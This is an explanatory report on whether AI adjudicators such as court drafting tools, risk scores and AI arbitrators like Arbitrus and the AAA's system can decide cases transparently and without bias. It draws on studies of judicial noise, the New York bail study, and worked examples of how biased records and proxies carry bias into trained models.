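# Can AI adjudicators give transparent, bias-free decisions?

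## What AI adjudicators are, and what bias and transparency mean

An AI adjudicator is a computer system that decides disputes or applications affecting a person's rights or interests, or drafts those decisions. The cases can range from a tenant's claim for the return of a deposit to a prisoner's petition against a conviction. Statistical software has advised judges for years, but the current debate stems more from language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next word in large amounts of text and then to follow instructions. A language model can read a case file and write both a ruling and an opinion supporting it, in prose much like a judge's.

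Courts have mostly turned to these systems because they have too many cases. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a survey of court AI in Brazil, China and the United States, reports that Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023 and that the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year. Caseloads like these are a reason to want faster decisions. Testing the separate claim that machines would also judge more fairly and openly than people first requires defining bias and transparency.

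### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind is the risk score. A program compares a defendant's record with those of past defendants and gives the judge a number, such as a rating of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The program doesn't write an opinion, and the judge still sets bail or passes sentence. Ferrari and colleagues describe risk assessment as the one area where American courts adopted algorithms on a large scale. The best-known product, COMPAS, has been in dispute for a decade. By contrast, a 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice forbids courts to use AI that predicts crime or reoffending from personality traits or behavioural profiles.

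A drafting model turns the file into a research memo, a summary or a whole draft judgment, which a human judge edits and signs. Most of the recent growth has been in tools of this kind. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), by the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), counts 176 court-technology tools, most of them European. CEPEJ added 51 of these to its count in 2025, and 33 of those support decisions in some way. It connects this shift with the use of language models for research and drafting.

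Brazil's courts have built several such tools. ASSIS, at the Rio de Janeiro state court, drafts decisions at a judge's request from the case file and earlier rulings, and the Superior Court of Justice uses Logos to draft rulings. The 2025 resolution requires a human to review generated text before it enters a decision and bars judges from asking a model what the outcome should be. In China, the Shenzhen courts use a language-model system that covers 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (2026). Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Those figures come from the court that built the system and don't measure the quality of the judgments. In a Pakistani trial that did assess quality, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, together with training for the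 judges, raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3 percent with no obvious drop in the standard of judgments, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

American courts are at an earlier stage. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting a tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters report published by LAist. The court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, though its contract also permits tests on live cases.

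A deciding model would issue rulings without requiring a human to approve them. Good evidence that any court uses one is hard to find, and CEPEJ notes that it has received no reports of fully automated decisions without any human supervision. Private arbitration may adopt deciding models before courts do, and the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform.

Most claims to the contrary concern China. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, writes that the Chinese government claims AI adjudicates millions of cases a year. Ferrari and colleagues, who rely on secondary literature for China, describe a system in Hangzhou that can decide e-commerce, product-liability and copyright disputes, but add that outsiders cannot tell how much AI shapes Chinese judgments overall. In March 2026, however, Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's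 Court, gave the official position to the national legislature: AI must keep an "assistive" role, and only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026).

That rule establishes who is responsible for a judgment, but not who composed it. A national model called FaXin, which the same court introduced in 2024, alerts a supervisor whenever a judge's decision departs from its recommendation, and the record becomes part of the judge's performance review. The judge still signs every judgment, but has a good reason to sign what the model proposed. Incentives therefore partly determine whether the model is drafting or deciding, regardless of the formal rules.

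### The Estonian robot judge

Estonia is the most repeated example of a country with an AI judge, but the example is wrong. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for a backlog of small claims. Others repeated the story within days, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). The ministry's correction, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), calls the *Wired* article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project or even planned one. Mystal, in April 2026, still lists Estonia as a country that uses AI judges for small claims.

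The confusion might come from Estonia's payment order procedure. A creditor with a claim of up to €8,000 can apply online, and algorithms prepare the order from the information that the parties supply. The order can then be enforced like a court judgment. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) explains that staff at one county court still check matters such as jurisdiction and the delivery of documents. Although the computer generates a binding order, the procedure allows no assessment of the merits of a claim, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*. Estonian courts stopped using it for payday loans after judges noticed that many of the loans broke the principles of responsible lending.

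Elsewhere in the Estonian courts, AI mainly does back-office work such as transcription and anonymisation. Susi and Susi (2025), in *Digitalising Justice*, a study for the European Union's rights agency, found no plans to use it in judicial decisions. However, Estonia's development plan for the courts up to 2030 foresees AI helping to draft decisions in standard cases, with judges keeping final responsibility. If that happens, Estonia will have a drafting model, as Brazil does now.

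### How a language model gets from a case file to a verdict

Suppose a tenant sues for the return of a deposit and a court gives the file to a language model. Long before this, developers pre-trained the model on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the word that actually came next more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next word | all the words before it). The text includes statutes and judgments, but also newspaper stories and online quarrels about landlords. Whatever the model learns about tenancy law is spread through its weights and mixed with everything else it learns, rather than entered by anyone as a set of rules.

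In the next stage, post-training, people or other models grade the network's answers, and the developers adjust the weights towards answers that earn high grades. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and writes in the form of a judgment when asked. The grades are typically based on the finished text alone.

Then the court's software assembles a prompt containing instructions, the relevant law, the lease, both sides' statements and a request for a decision. Some systems also fetch earlier cases and add them to the prompt; the Pakistani assistant draws on a library of nearly 130,000 judicial texts. Everything in the prompt, including the tenant's name, address and spelling, can affect every word of the answer.

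The network now computes its way through the prompt. The intermediate numbers in this computation are its activations, and at the end of it each possible next word has a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, the sum is over all candidate words, and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next word.

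If the draft has reached the words "The claim is", and the only possible next words are "allowed", with a score of 2, and "dismissed", with a score of 1, then at a temperature of 1 the model writes "allowed" 73 percent of the time. The tenant therefore loses roughly one run in four on an identical file. At a temperature of 0.5, the model writes "allowed" 88 percent of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, it picks the higher-scoring word almost every time. Real opinions are longer and messier than this, and many current models first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which becomes part of the text the verdict depends on, but the model still chooses each word in the same way.

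The model generates its written opinion in the same loop as its verdict, drawing each word from a set of probabilities. If the verdict comes first, the reasons continue a text that already contains it, and the model could have written equally fluent reasons for dismissing the claim had the draw gone the other way. If the reasons come first, they can influence the verdict, because the model computes the verdict from a text that includes them. Even then, the model also computes each word directly from the whole file, and nothing in the procedure forces the opinion to mention every detail that made a difference. The computation took place in the model's activations, which the opinion does not record.

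Eric Posner, a law professor who has run experiments comparing models with judges, made much the same point in a lecture in April 2026. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports him saying that models give plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". The mechanism does not show that the reasons are false, either, and only experiments can settle the question.

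### Bias and noise

In this report, bias means a systematic shift in decisions caused by a factor that should not count. A model is biased if it dismisses deposit claims more often when the tenant has a foreign-looking surname and the files are otherwise the same. Noise means unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, without favouring any particular side or group. For example, the same file might produce a win for the tenant on Monday and a loss on Tuesday purely by chance.

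People often confuse noise with bias, but a system can easily improve on one without improving on the other. Turning the temperature down removes most of the noise in the example above, but it doesn't reduce bias and may even strengthen its effect. If a surname is enough to push "dismissed" above "allowed", then at a temperature near zero every tenant with such a surname loses. Ferrari and colleagues have a similar worry about FaXin. They argue that it may well smooth out the quirks of individual judges while entrenching a bias towards conformity, because the judgments it influences later become its training data.

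This definition of bias depends on which factors ought not to count. The law forbids basing decisions on protected attributes such as race, sex or religion. But lawyers disagree about whether other factors, such as sympathy for one of the parties, should influence a judge at all. A finding of bias based on one of these factors is sound only if the view it assumes about how judges should decide is sound.

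A protected attribute can still affect a decision after it is deleted from the file. A tenant's postcode, for example, may reveal their ethnicity nearly as well as their surname does. Permitted information that reveals a protected attribute is called a proxy, and a model can learn to use proxies even if nobody intended it to.

The usual way to look for bias is a counterfactual test, in which the tester runs the same case twice with one detail changed and checks whether the decision changes. One pair of runs proves little because of noise, so a tester would run the deposit case perhaps a hundred times under each surname and compare how often the tenant wins. The test is simple and rather powerful, but it can only find biases related to the details the tester thinks to vary. For example, changing the surname but not the postcode will not detect a bias that works through the postcode.

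### Three meanings of transparency

"Transparent" is even harder to define. It can mean that the system gives reasons the tenant can follow without a lawyer. Language models are very good at writing such reasons, but risk scores don't include them.

Transparency can also mean that the stated reasons are faithful: they name the factors that actually changed the decision. An opinion may clearly discuss the inventory and the condition of the carpet when it was the surname that changed the result. The tenant can check from the text whether the stated reasons are legally sound, but not whether they determined the decision.

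The third meaning is that outsiders can inspect the system by examining how its makers built it, running their own cases through it, and seeing the results of other people's tests. Brazil goes some way towards this by requiring courts to register every AI tool on a national platform. Chinese litigants see the final judgment but not the data or algorithms behind FaXin's recommendation. Sometimes the parties do not learn that AI was involved. Court policy in Los Angeles and Riverside requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, and both courts declined to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew of the tests.

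Each of these can exist without the others. Anyone can fully inspect a published points formula for granting bail, yet the defendant gets no reasons in any ordinary sense. A model whose weights anyone may download is also open to inspection, but its opinions may be unfaithful.

### The claim

This report examines the claim that an AI adjudicator can decide disputes without human bias and give its reasons in plain language for anyone to check. This combines at least four separate claims.

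The claim that AI adjudicators can give transparent, bias-free decisions makes several assumptions. One is that the machine is free of the biases that affect human judges. Even if it is, it could have other biases, perhaps a sensitivity to the order in which the file lists the parties, so "without human bias" does not imply "without bias". A second assumption, which hardly anyone disputes, is that the machine gives its reasons in plain language. The claim also assumes that those reasons are the ones that produced the decision, since otherwise checking them would tell the reader little about bias, and that outsiders have enough access to check them. The courts now using language models mostly use them for drafts, so the litigant receives the joint product of a model and a judge, and either may add a bias or correct one.

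People on both sides of the debate tend to accept or reject the claims made for AI adjudicators as a whole. Mystal, who rejects them, describes boosters as promising "nonpartisan, unbiased, purely logical decision-making". Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, promises much less. "I'm not saying my machine isn't even biased," he told CalMatters. "I'm saying we can test it". Klapper sees being able to test it as the advantage over human judges. His company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published the results at the time of that interview.

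## The case that machines can judge with less bias than people

Klapper promises only that people can test his machine. Other supporters think a machine would already be fairer than a human judge. Zoe McCallum made that case in November 2026 in an essay for Inforrm's Blog, a British site on media law. According to *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that takes its title from the essay, McCallum argues that an AI understands the whole of the law, that the time of day doesn't affect its judgments, and that it makes things up far less than it used to. She responds to worries about AI bias by saying that even a slight test would show humans to be far more biased.

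Downes replies that having a machine as one's judge still feels wrong, and that the essay fails to ask why. He thinks people sense countless differences between cases that they couldn't name. That may be true, but nobody can check a difference that the judge can't name, and the judge could as easily be reacting to the defendant's accent as to anything relevant.

Some scholars regard unease about machine deciders as itself a bias. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, complains that scholars worry a great deal about machines' bias against people but rarely about people's bias against machines. He thinks this is a mistake because "our bias against nonhuman deciders is bad for us". He gives the example of a country that rejects self-driving cars over one fatal crash but tolerates the deaths human drivers cause, and so may end up with more deaths. By the same reasoning, an AI adjudicator should be compared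 with the judge it would replace, so the case for it starts with evidence about human judgment.

### How much human decisions vary

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, collected 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time at the start of each session, but almost never by the end. The researchers suggested that making one decision after another wears judges down, so they fall back on the default of leaving the prisoner where he is, though the study didn't measure hunger or tiredness directly.

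Another explanation for the pattern is that the cases were not heard in random order. For *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) asked people involved in the hearings how the boards worked. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers, so the end of a session had more cases that were likely to fail at any hour. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

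Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, raised a different objection. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and refusals about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last few minutes with short ones, which are more often refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this habit could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings even if the judges never got tired. Judges may still become somewhat harsher as a session wears on, but the original study is weak evidence for an effect anywhere near as large as its famous graph suggests.

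The evidence on asylum is much stronger. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared the decisions of American immigration judges who sat in the same court and heard applicants of the same nationality. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so each judge should have had a similar mix of strong and weak claims. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 percent. Nationwide, female judges granted asylum in about 54 percent of cases and male judges in about 37 percent.

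A gap like the one in Miami is hard to justify, and from the applicant's side it is mostly noise. A single model that decided every case would eliminate the differences between judges, even if it were as harsh as the harshest judge in Miami. The study shows that the judges disagreed, but not which of them was right. Inconsistency among judges is therefore a good argument that a machine could reduce noise, but not that it would reduce bias.

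### What a machine could do better

One argument is that a machine is free of any bias that depends on having a body or a personal stake. A program doesn't get tired, so it performs the same computation at any time of day. It also has no career to protect or friends among the lawyers. This is a real advantage, but the program may still have learned biases from its data.

Supporters also point out that people can make a machine ignore a factor. Developers can leave race out of a risk score's inputs, so the formula can't use it directly. A court using a language model can delete a tenant's name from the file or instruct the model to disregard it.

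Judges often give themselves similar instructions, with mixed results. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave sitting judges hypothetical cases, some of which contained information they were legally required to disregard. The judges disregarded an inadmissible confession, but other forbidden information, such as a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege or an offer made in settlement talks, shifted their decisions.

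When a machine judges a case, deleting a fact from its input is much more reliable than telling it to ignore the fact, although any proxies for the fact remain. An instruction only adds words to the prompt, and it takes experiments like those comparing GPT models with federal judges to find out whether the model follows it.

The most developed argument concerns detecting bias. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, start from how hard it is to prove that a person has discriminated. Someone who turns down a black applicant can nearly always give another reason, and may sincerely believe it. Statistics about the decision-maker's past choices help only if there are enough similar cases to compare. Nobody can give a judge the same file again with a different surname and expect a fresh decision, because the judge remembers the first one.

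With an algorithm, the tester can do exactly that. Suppose a model hears the deposit case 100 times under each of two surnames, and the tenant wins 73 times under one and 60 times under the other. The estimated effect of the surname is

P(win | file, surname A) − P(win | file, surname B) = 0.73 − 0.60 = 0.13

The standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to move such an estimate, is √(0.73 × 0.27/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100), or about 6.6 percentage points. A gap of 13 points is about twice that size, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The whole test might take an afternoon, even with 1,000 runs under each surname. That many runs would reduce the standard error to about 2.1 points, and chance alone would then almost never produce a 13-point gap.

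Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein also divide the process into two algorithms. A training algorithm uses past data to produce a screener, which scores new cases. People choose which outcome the training algorithm should predict, which data it learns from and which inputs it may use. Most of the ways discrimination can enter the process involve these choices. The developer of an algorithm has to write them down, whereas a human decision-maker makes similar choices without stating them.

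This conclusion depends on regulation that requires developers to keep the training data, the objective and the screener itself, and to let investigators examine them. Without such rules, an algorithm could hide discrimination quite well. The conclusion also concerns prediction formulas, whose objective is a single measurable outcome, such as whether a defendant returns to court. A language model is a harder case because its training data is vast and its objective, after post-training, includes whatever the graders preferred. Investigators can still re-run the file through a language model, but identifying bias from the developer's recorded choices is much more difficult.

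### The New York bail study

The best evidence that an algorithm could outperform judges comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, so the judge was making a prediction that researchers could later check.

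The study covered 758,027 defendants who faced this decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released nearly three-quarters of them, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. The study used gradient-boosted decision trees, a type of model that adds up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions. The model used each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, ethnicity or sex. The study tested the model on cases left out of its training data.

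The judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released then failed to appear in court. In the main simulation, the model ranked everyone by risk and jailed the riskiest defendants first. When it jailed as many people as the judges had, the rate of failure to appear fell by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, it could match the judges' rate while jailing 41.9 percent fewer people.

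These figures have a serious weakness because researchers can observe whether defendants return to court only when judges release them. The model would free some of the people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The simulation assumes that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. But the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records omit, such as a defendant swearing never to come back. If so, the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggest, and the simulation overstates the gain.

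The main answer is a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. From the lenient judge's 90, the algorithm picks the 10 it rates riskiest, and the researcher counts them as jailed. The researcher knows what the remaining 80 did, because the lenient judge released them, and can compare them with the strict judge's 80 without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

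This comparison is fair if the two judges receive similar defendants, which is plausible where the court's schedule determines who hears which case. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges here too. But the method can only test what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge does, so the large reduction in jailing still depends on the assumption about defendants who were not released.

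Another of the study's results bears on Downes's objection. The researchers trained a second model on the same records to predict what the judges would decide. This model lacked whatever the judges had sensed in the courtroom, yet it chose whom to release better than they did. The judges' unrecorded impressions seem to have hurt their decisions more than they helped, at least for predicting who would return to court.

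The racial effects depended on the constraints placed on the algorithm. Black defendants made up 48.8 percent of all defendants and 57.3 percent of those whom the judges jailed. With no racial constraint, the algorithm raised their share of the jailed group slightly, to 59.8 percent, although race was not an input. When the algorithm had to match the judges' racial shares, the drop in failures to appear was practically unchanged at 24.6 percent. The strictest version capped the black and Hispanic shares of the jailed group at their shares of all defendants or their shares under the judges, whichever was lower. Failures to appear still fell by 22.7 percent.

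So the algorithm could jail fewer black defendants than the judges while making better predictions. It did so because the researchers designed it to, which required using information about race. Leaving race out of the inputs did not produce this result by itself.

All of these gains are simulated. No judge used the algorithm, and a real court would have had to decide when judges could overrule it. The result also depends on being able to check bail decisions against whether the defendant later comes to court, and most disputes have no such measurable outcome. In the deposit case, nothing happens afterwards to show whether the tenant deserved to win. A developer who says that an AI can decide contract disputes fairly needs another standard of comparison.

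### Arbitrus

Companies now make this claim most boldly in private arbitration. Parties to a contract can agree to take any dispute to an arbitrator instead of a court, and American courts will usually enforce the result. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025) reported that the startup Fortuna Arbitration planned to open an automated service, Arbitrus, that February. The founders were Kimo Gandall, then a Harvard law student, the computer scientist Kenny McLaren and the lawyer Brian Potts. Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise* reports that the company released the product, and repeats the founders' claim that it cuts the average cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

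Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) give the fullest account in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, a paper that is also a sales pitch. They are formalists, meaning that they want judges to apply the words of legal rules to the facts without adding sympathy or policy. They value predictability most, and they think human arbitrators are often unpredictable, misapply the law and have reasons to please whoever hired them.

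Their argument about bias mainly concerns such conflicts of interest. American courts can refuse to uphold an arbitration clause that fails to provide a neutral arbitrator, and they can cancel an award if the arbitrator was evidently partial. In one case the paper cites, a federal appeals court found grounds to cancel an award in favour of the drinks company Monster Energy because the arbitrator had not disclosed owning a share of JAMS, the arbitration firm that ran the case and did regular business with Monster. A program can't own shares, and it has no stake in whether a company that keeps losing takes its disputes elsewhere. Gandall and colleagues conclude that a robot "physically cannot be partial". They concede that somebody could program it to favour the company, but say this would leave evidence in the code.

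This argument is persuasive about an arbitrator's personal interests, but Fortuna has clients too. The businesses that write arbitration clauses choose the arbitration service, so the service depends on their business whether its arbitrators are people or programs. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge this worry about arbitration companies, but reply that Arbitrus has to follow the rules in its code. Yet they also say that Fortuna can adjust how it grades the system's output to suit clients, such as an insurer that prefers opinions citing the policy itself over common-law rules. They suggest that training the models on an industry's preferences works better than prompting alone. A preference about citations may be harmless, but it shows that a client's wishes can influence the system through training.

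The evidence in the code is also less useful than it sounds. The paper's example is the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where a line of Python generated a false figure for the insurance fund. An investigator can read a line like that. If a neural network trained on past awards learns that companies usually win, no single line of code shows it, and someone would have to run counterfactual tests to detect the tendency.

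The founders don't promise to remove every kind of bias. In a footnote, they acknowledge that an AI might associate some personal characteristics with trustworthiness, and that this could raise legal problems such as discrimination. They add that courts have accepted such biases when they make decisions more accurate, citing a 2016 Wisconsin ruling that allowed COMPAS to take a defendant's sex into account. Someone who thinks sex should never count would call this system biased, however accurate it was.

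Arbitrus writes the kind of opinion a reader would expect from a human arbitrator, setting out in plain English the issue, the legal rule, its application to the facts and the conclusion. After the parties file their briefs and evidence and answer written questions, software turns the material into numerical features. Several classification models then vote for one of four results: a win for the claimant, a win for the respondent, a partial outcome, or dismissal or some other result. Votes from more accurate models count for more. Language models receive the result only after this vote, then search for similar past cases and write an explanation.

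The opinion therefore can't be the reasoning that produced the decision. Gandall and colleagues are open about the opinion coming after the decision and present this order as an advantage, since the result doesn't depend on a language model's random word choices. This makes the decision more repeatable, but a losing party can't learn for certain from the opinion why the classifiers voted as they did.

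In one of the published opinions, Emily Carter, an invented claimant, sues a health insurer that refused to cover her. The opinion begins by ruling for the insurer, on the ground that she failed to supply proof of income after several requests. But according to its later analysis, Carter sent the updated document three days after the insurer asked for it and then heard nothing. The opinion ends by suggesting that the refusal "may not be entirely justified". A language model that had to defend a result it didn't choose might well write something this contradictory, though one such opinion doesn't prove that this was the cause.

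### The test on 100 hypothetical cases

The founders tested Arbitrus on 100 invented disputes. A language model wrote a brief for each side, Arbitrus decided the case, and human researchers graded the opinion. They counted no hallucinations (facts, cases or concepts that don't exist), no opinions that failed to resolve the issues in dispute, and two that didn't cite relevant legal authority.

None of these grades measures bias. The researchers didn't test whether swapping the parties' names or changing a claimant's sex would change the result. They also didn't check whether the right side won. An opinion could count as grounded even if a better legal answer existed, and Gandall and colleagues say that finding the best answer would take much more research, if it is possible at all.

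The grading seems generous as well. In one case, the insurer NorthStar refuses to pay for a factory fire and blames poor maintenance. The opinion relies on an Oregon decision about whether a claim qualified under the state's guaranty scheme for insolvent insurers, which has little to do with maintenance. The researchers recorded no problem with this opinion or the other 11 insurance opinions.

Respondents, the parties defending against a claim, won 66 of the 100 cases in the test, including 10 of the 12 insurance disputes and 40 of the 62 contract disputes. Claimants won four of the five corporate cases. The paper says that the overall pattern "could indicate structural bias", but its authors think it more likely that respondents had the law on their side and claimants relied more on appeals to fairness. They add that insurers' refusals mostly survive appeal. A footnote in the paper weakens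 this point, because it reports that 83 percent of appeals succeeded against one kind of refusal, the denial of prior authorisation for treatment.

Chance is a poor explanation for the split, since a fair coin tossed 100 times would land heads at least 66 times in fewer than one in a thousand trials. But there is no reason to expect respondents to win exactly half of all disputes. To tell whether 66 was too many, the founders would have needed cases with agreed answers or experienced arbitrators' decisions on the same briefs, and they recommend the latter for future research. Yet they already state in the paper's opening pages that Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators. They instead compare it with legal research tools, which a Stanford study found to hallucinate in 17 to 33 percent of answers.

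Fortuna planned to keep people in the process at first. A human reviews the final amount awarded and confirms any ruling that would end a case early. Human reviewers also check the first few arbitrations for a new client, and the company expects to phase out these checks as the system proves reliable. The reviewers grade whether each result matches what a human arbitrator would have decided, and the grades help train later versions. This is an odd target, because the people at Fortuna think most arbitrators aren't very good at their jobs.

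### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, has made a more cautious product. *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (AAA, 2025) announced its launch in November 2025. The system handles two-party construction disputes in which both sides agree to a decision based on documents alone, without an oral hearing. Both parties must opt in, or the case stays in the traditional process.

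The parties first submit their claims and evidence. The AI summarises each side's arguments, and the parties check that the summary is accurate. The AI then analyses the material and drafts an award. A human arbitrator trained by the AAA reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and signs the award. The AI therefore drafts awards but does not issue them, unlike the fully automated arbitrator that Fortuna wants to build.

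The parties' check is a useful addition because it lets a contractor point out, before the draft exists, that the AI has overlooked their main argument. Human arbitrators don't normally show the parties their notes halfway through a case. But the check covers only the AI's understanding of the submissions. A party who approves an accurate summary still can't see how the AI will weigh one side's evidence against the other's.

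The AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them by its account, and refined it with examples labelled by experts. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the method as applying past decisions and a standard rulebook to the facts of a new case. This should help make awards consistent with one another, but if past arbitrators tended to favour main contractors over subcontractors, the system could repeat that bias.

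In its launch statement, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) attributes fairness, transparency and trust to the combination of AI and human oversight, but it doesn't promise freedom from bias. Its more specific claims are about speed and cost. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in February that, according to the AAA, early testing had shown 20 to 25 percent faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35 percent.

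Those savings can't have come from completed live cases. Quinn Emanuel found that as of March 2026, four months after the launch, the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards. Part of the delay is probably because both sides must agree to use it, and once a dispute has started, a party who benefits from a slow process has little reason to choose a fast one. That same month the product won a legal technology award, and the American Arbitration Association called the service "fast, cost-effective, and trusted" in *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026).

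The AAA planned from the start to extend the system to other industries, other types of case and larger claims, and later to multi-party or cross-border disputes. In February 2026 it expected to begin expanding that year. As of mid-May the service still covered only construction, and Quinn Emanuel expected other types of case to follow later in 2026.

The launch statement contains no results from counterfactual tests and no comparison between the AI's drafts and the decisions of arbitrators working alone. The AAA also doesn't appear to have published how often its human arbitrators change a draft, or whether their changes tend to help one side.

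## The case that trained systems carry bias forward

The AAA trained its AI arbitrator on past AAA awards. Critics of AI adjudication argue that a system trained on human decisions and writing will pick up the biases in both and apply them to every case it handles. How far this is true depends on the training data.

### How bias enters

A trained system carries bias forward most directly when past decisions are treated as the right answers. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with what the judge or arbitrator decided, and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Suppose that earlier judges dismissed deposit claims ten percentage points more often when the tenant had a foreign-looking surname, even though the claims were equally good. A model that reproduced their decisions perfectly would show the same gap, and it would score higher on the usual measure of accuracy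 than a model that treated both groups alike, whose predictions would match fewer of those decisions.

The main algorithm in the New York bail study avoided this problem by predicting missed court dates instead of judges' decisions. But predicting outcomes creates another problem when the records measure what the authorities noticed rather than what people did.

Two hypothetical districts, North and South, have 1,000 residents each. In both, 10 percent of residents commit one offence each. The police patrol North more heavily and detect 60 percent of offences there, compared with 30 percent in South.

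| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who offend | 100 | 100 |
| Share of offences that police detect | 60% | 30% |
| Offenders in the records | 60 | 30 |
| Offending rate according to the records | 6% | 3% |

A model trained on these records learns that living in North doubles the risk, although the true risk is identical. In symbols:

P(recorded | district) = P(offends | district) × P(detected | offends, district)

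The records contain only the left-hand side, so the model can't distinguish a district with more crime from one with more police. More data wouldn't help, because even with a million residents in each district, the estimates would only settle more firmly on 6 and 3 percent. Testing the model on new records wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Those records come from the same police, so the prediction of 6 percent for North would look accurate.

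The error can also grow. If the police move patrols in response to the scores and then detect 70 percent of offences in North and 20 percent in South, the next records will show rates of 7 and 2 percent. The apparent risk in North will then be three and a half times that in South, even though only the police have changed their behaviour.

How serious this problem is depends on the outcome being predicted. Courts notice nearly every missed hearing, whoever the defendant is, so the bail study is much less exposed to it. But a reoffending score such as COMPAS can be checked only against detected offences.

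### Why deleting the district's name fails

An obvious remedy is to remove the district from the data. But suppose that 90 percent of the people in North went to a certain school, compared with 10 percent of the people in South, and that the school stays in the file. Among its former pupils, the recorded offending rate is

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 3% = 5.7%

and among everyone else it is 3.3 percent. The model never sees the word "North", yet it still rates one group about 1.7 times as risky as the other.

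A second proxy makes matters worse. Suppose a bus route divides the two districts as sharply as the school does, and that within each district, riders are no more or less likely than other residents to have gone to the school. People who match North on both counts almost certainly live there, and their recorded rate is 5.96 percent, compared with 3.04 percent for people who match South on both. Together, these two ordinary facts about a person bring back nearly the whole false gap. They also create a new unfairness for a few people, because South residents who went to the school and take the bus now get North's score.

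Deleting the district's name also removes information needed to correct the bias. Someone who knew each person's district and both detection rates could divide 6 percent by 0.6 and 3 percent by 0.3 to recover the true rate of 10 percent in each district. The bail researchers needed information about race for a similar reason. In practice, detection rates are hard to find because an offence that nobody noticed leaves no record.

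### Thin data and web text

A model can also misjudge a group because its training data includes too few of the group's members. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of an estimated 10 percent rate is 0.3 percentage points. With 100 cases it is 3 points, so the model could easily put a small group's rate at 7 or 13 percent. Chance determines whether the estimate is too high or too low, but the estimate is fixed once training ends, so the error biases every decision about that group in the same direction.

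Language models also absorb bias from the text they learn from. *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review of the subject, describes how text collected from the web covers some languages, cultures and groups far more than others and links groups to particular attributes. Developers can't simply remove these patterns, because the same process that teaches a model to connect "tenant" with "lease" can teach it to connect a nationality with dishonesty.

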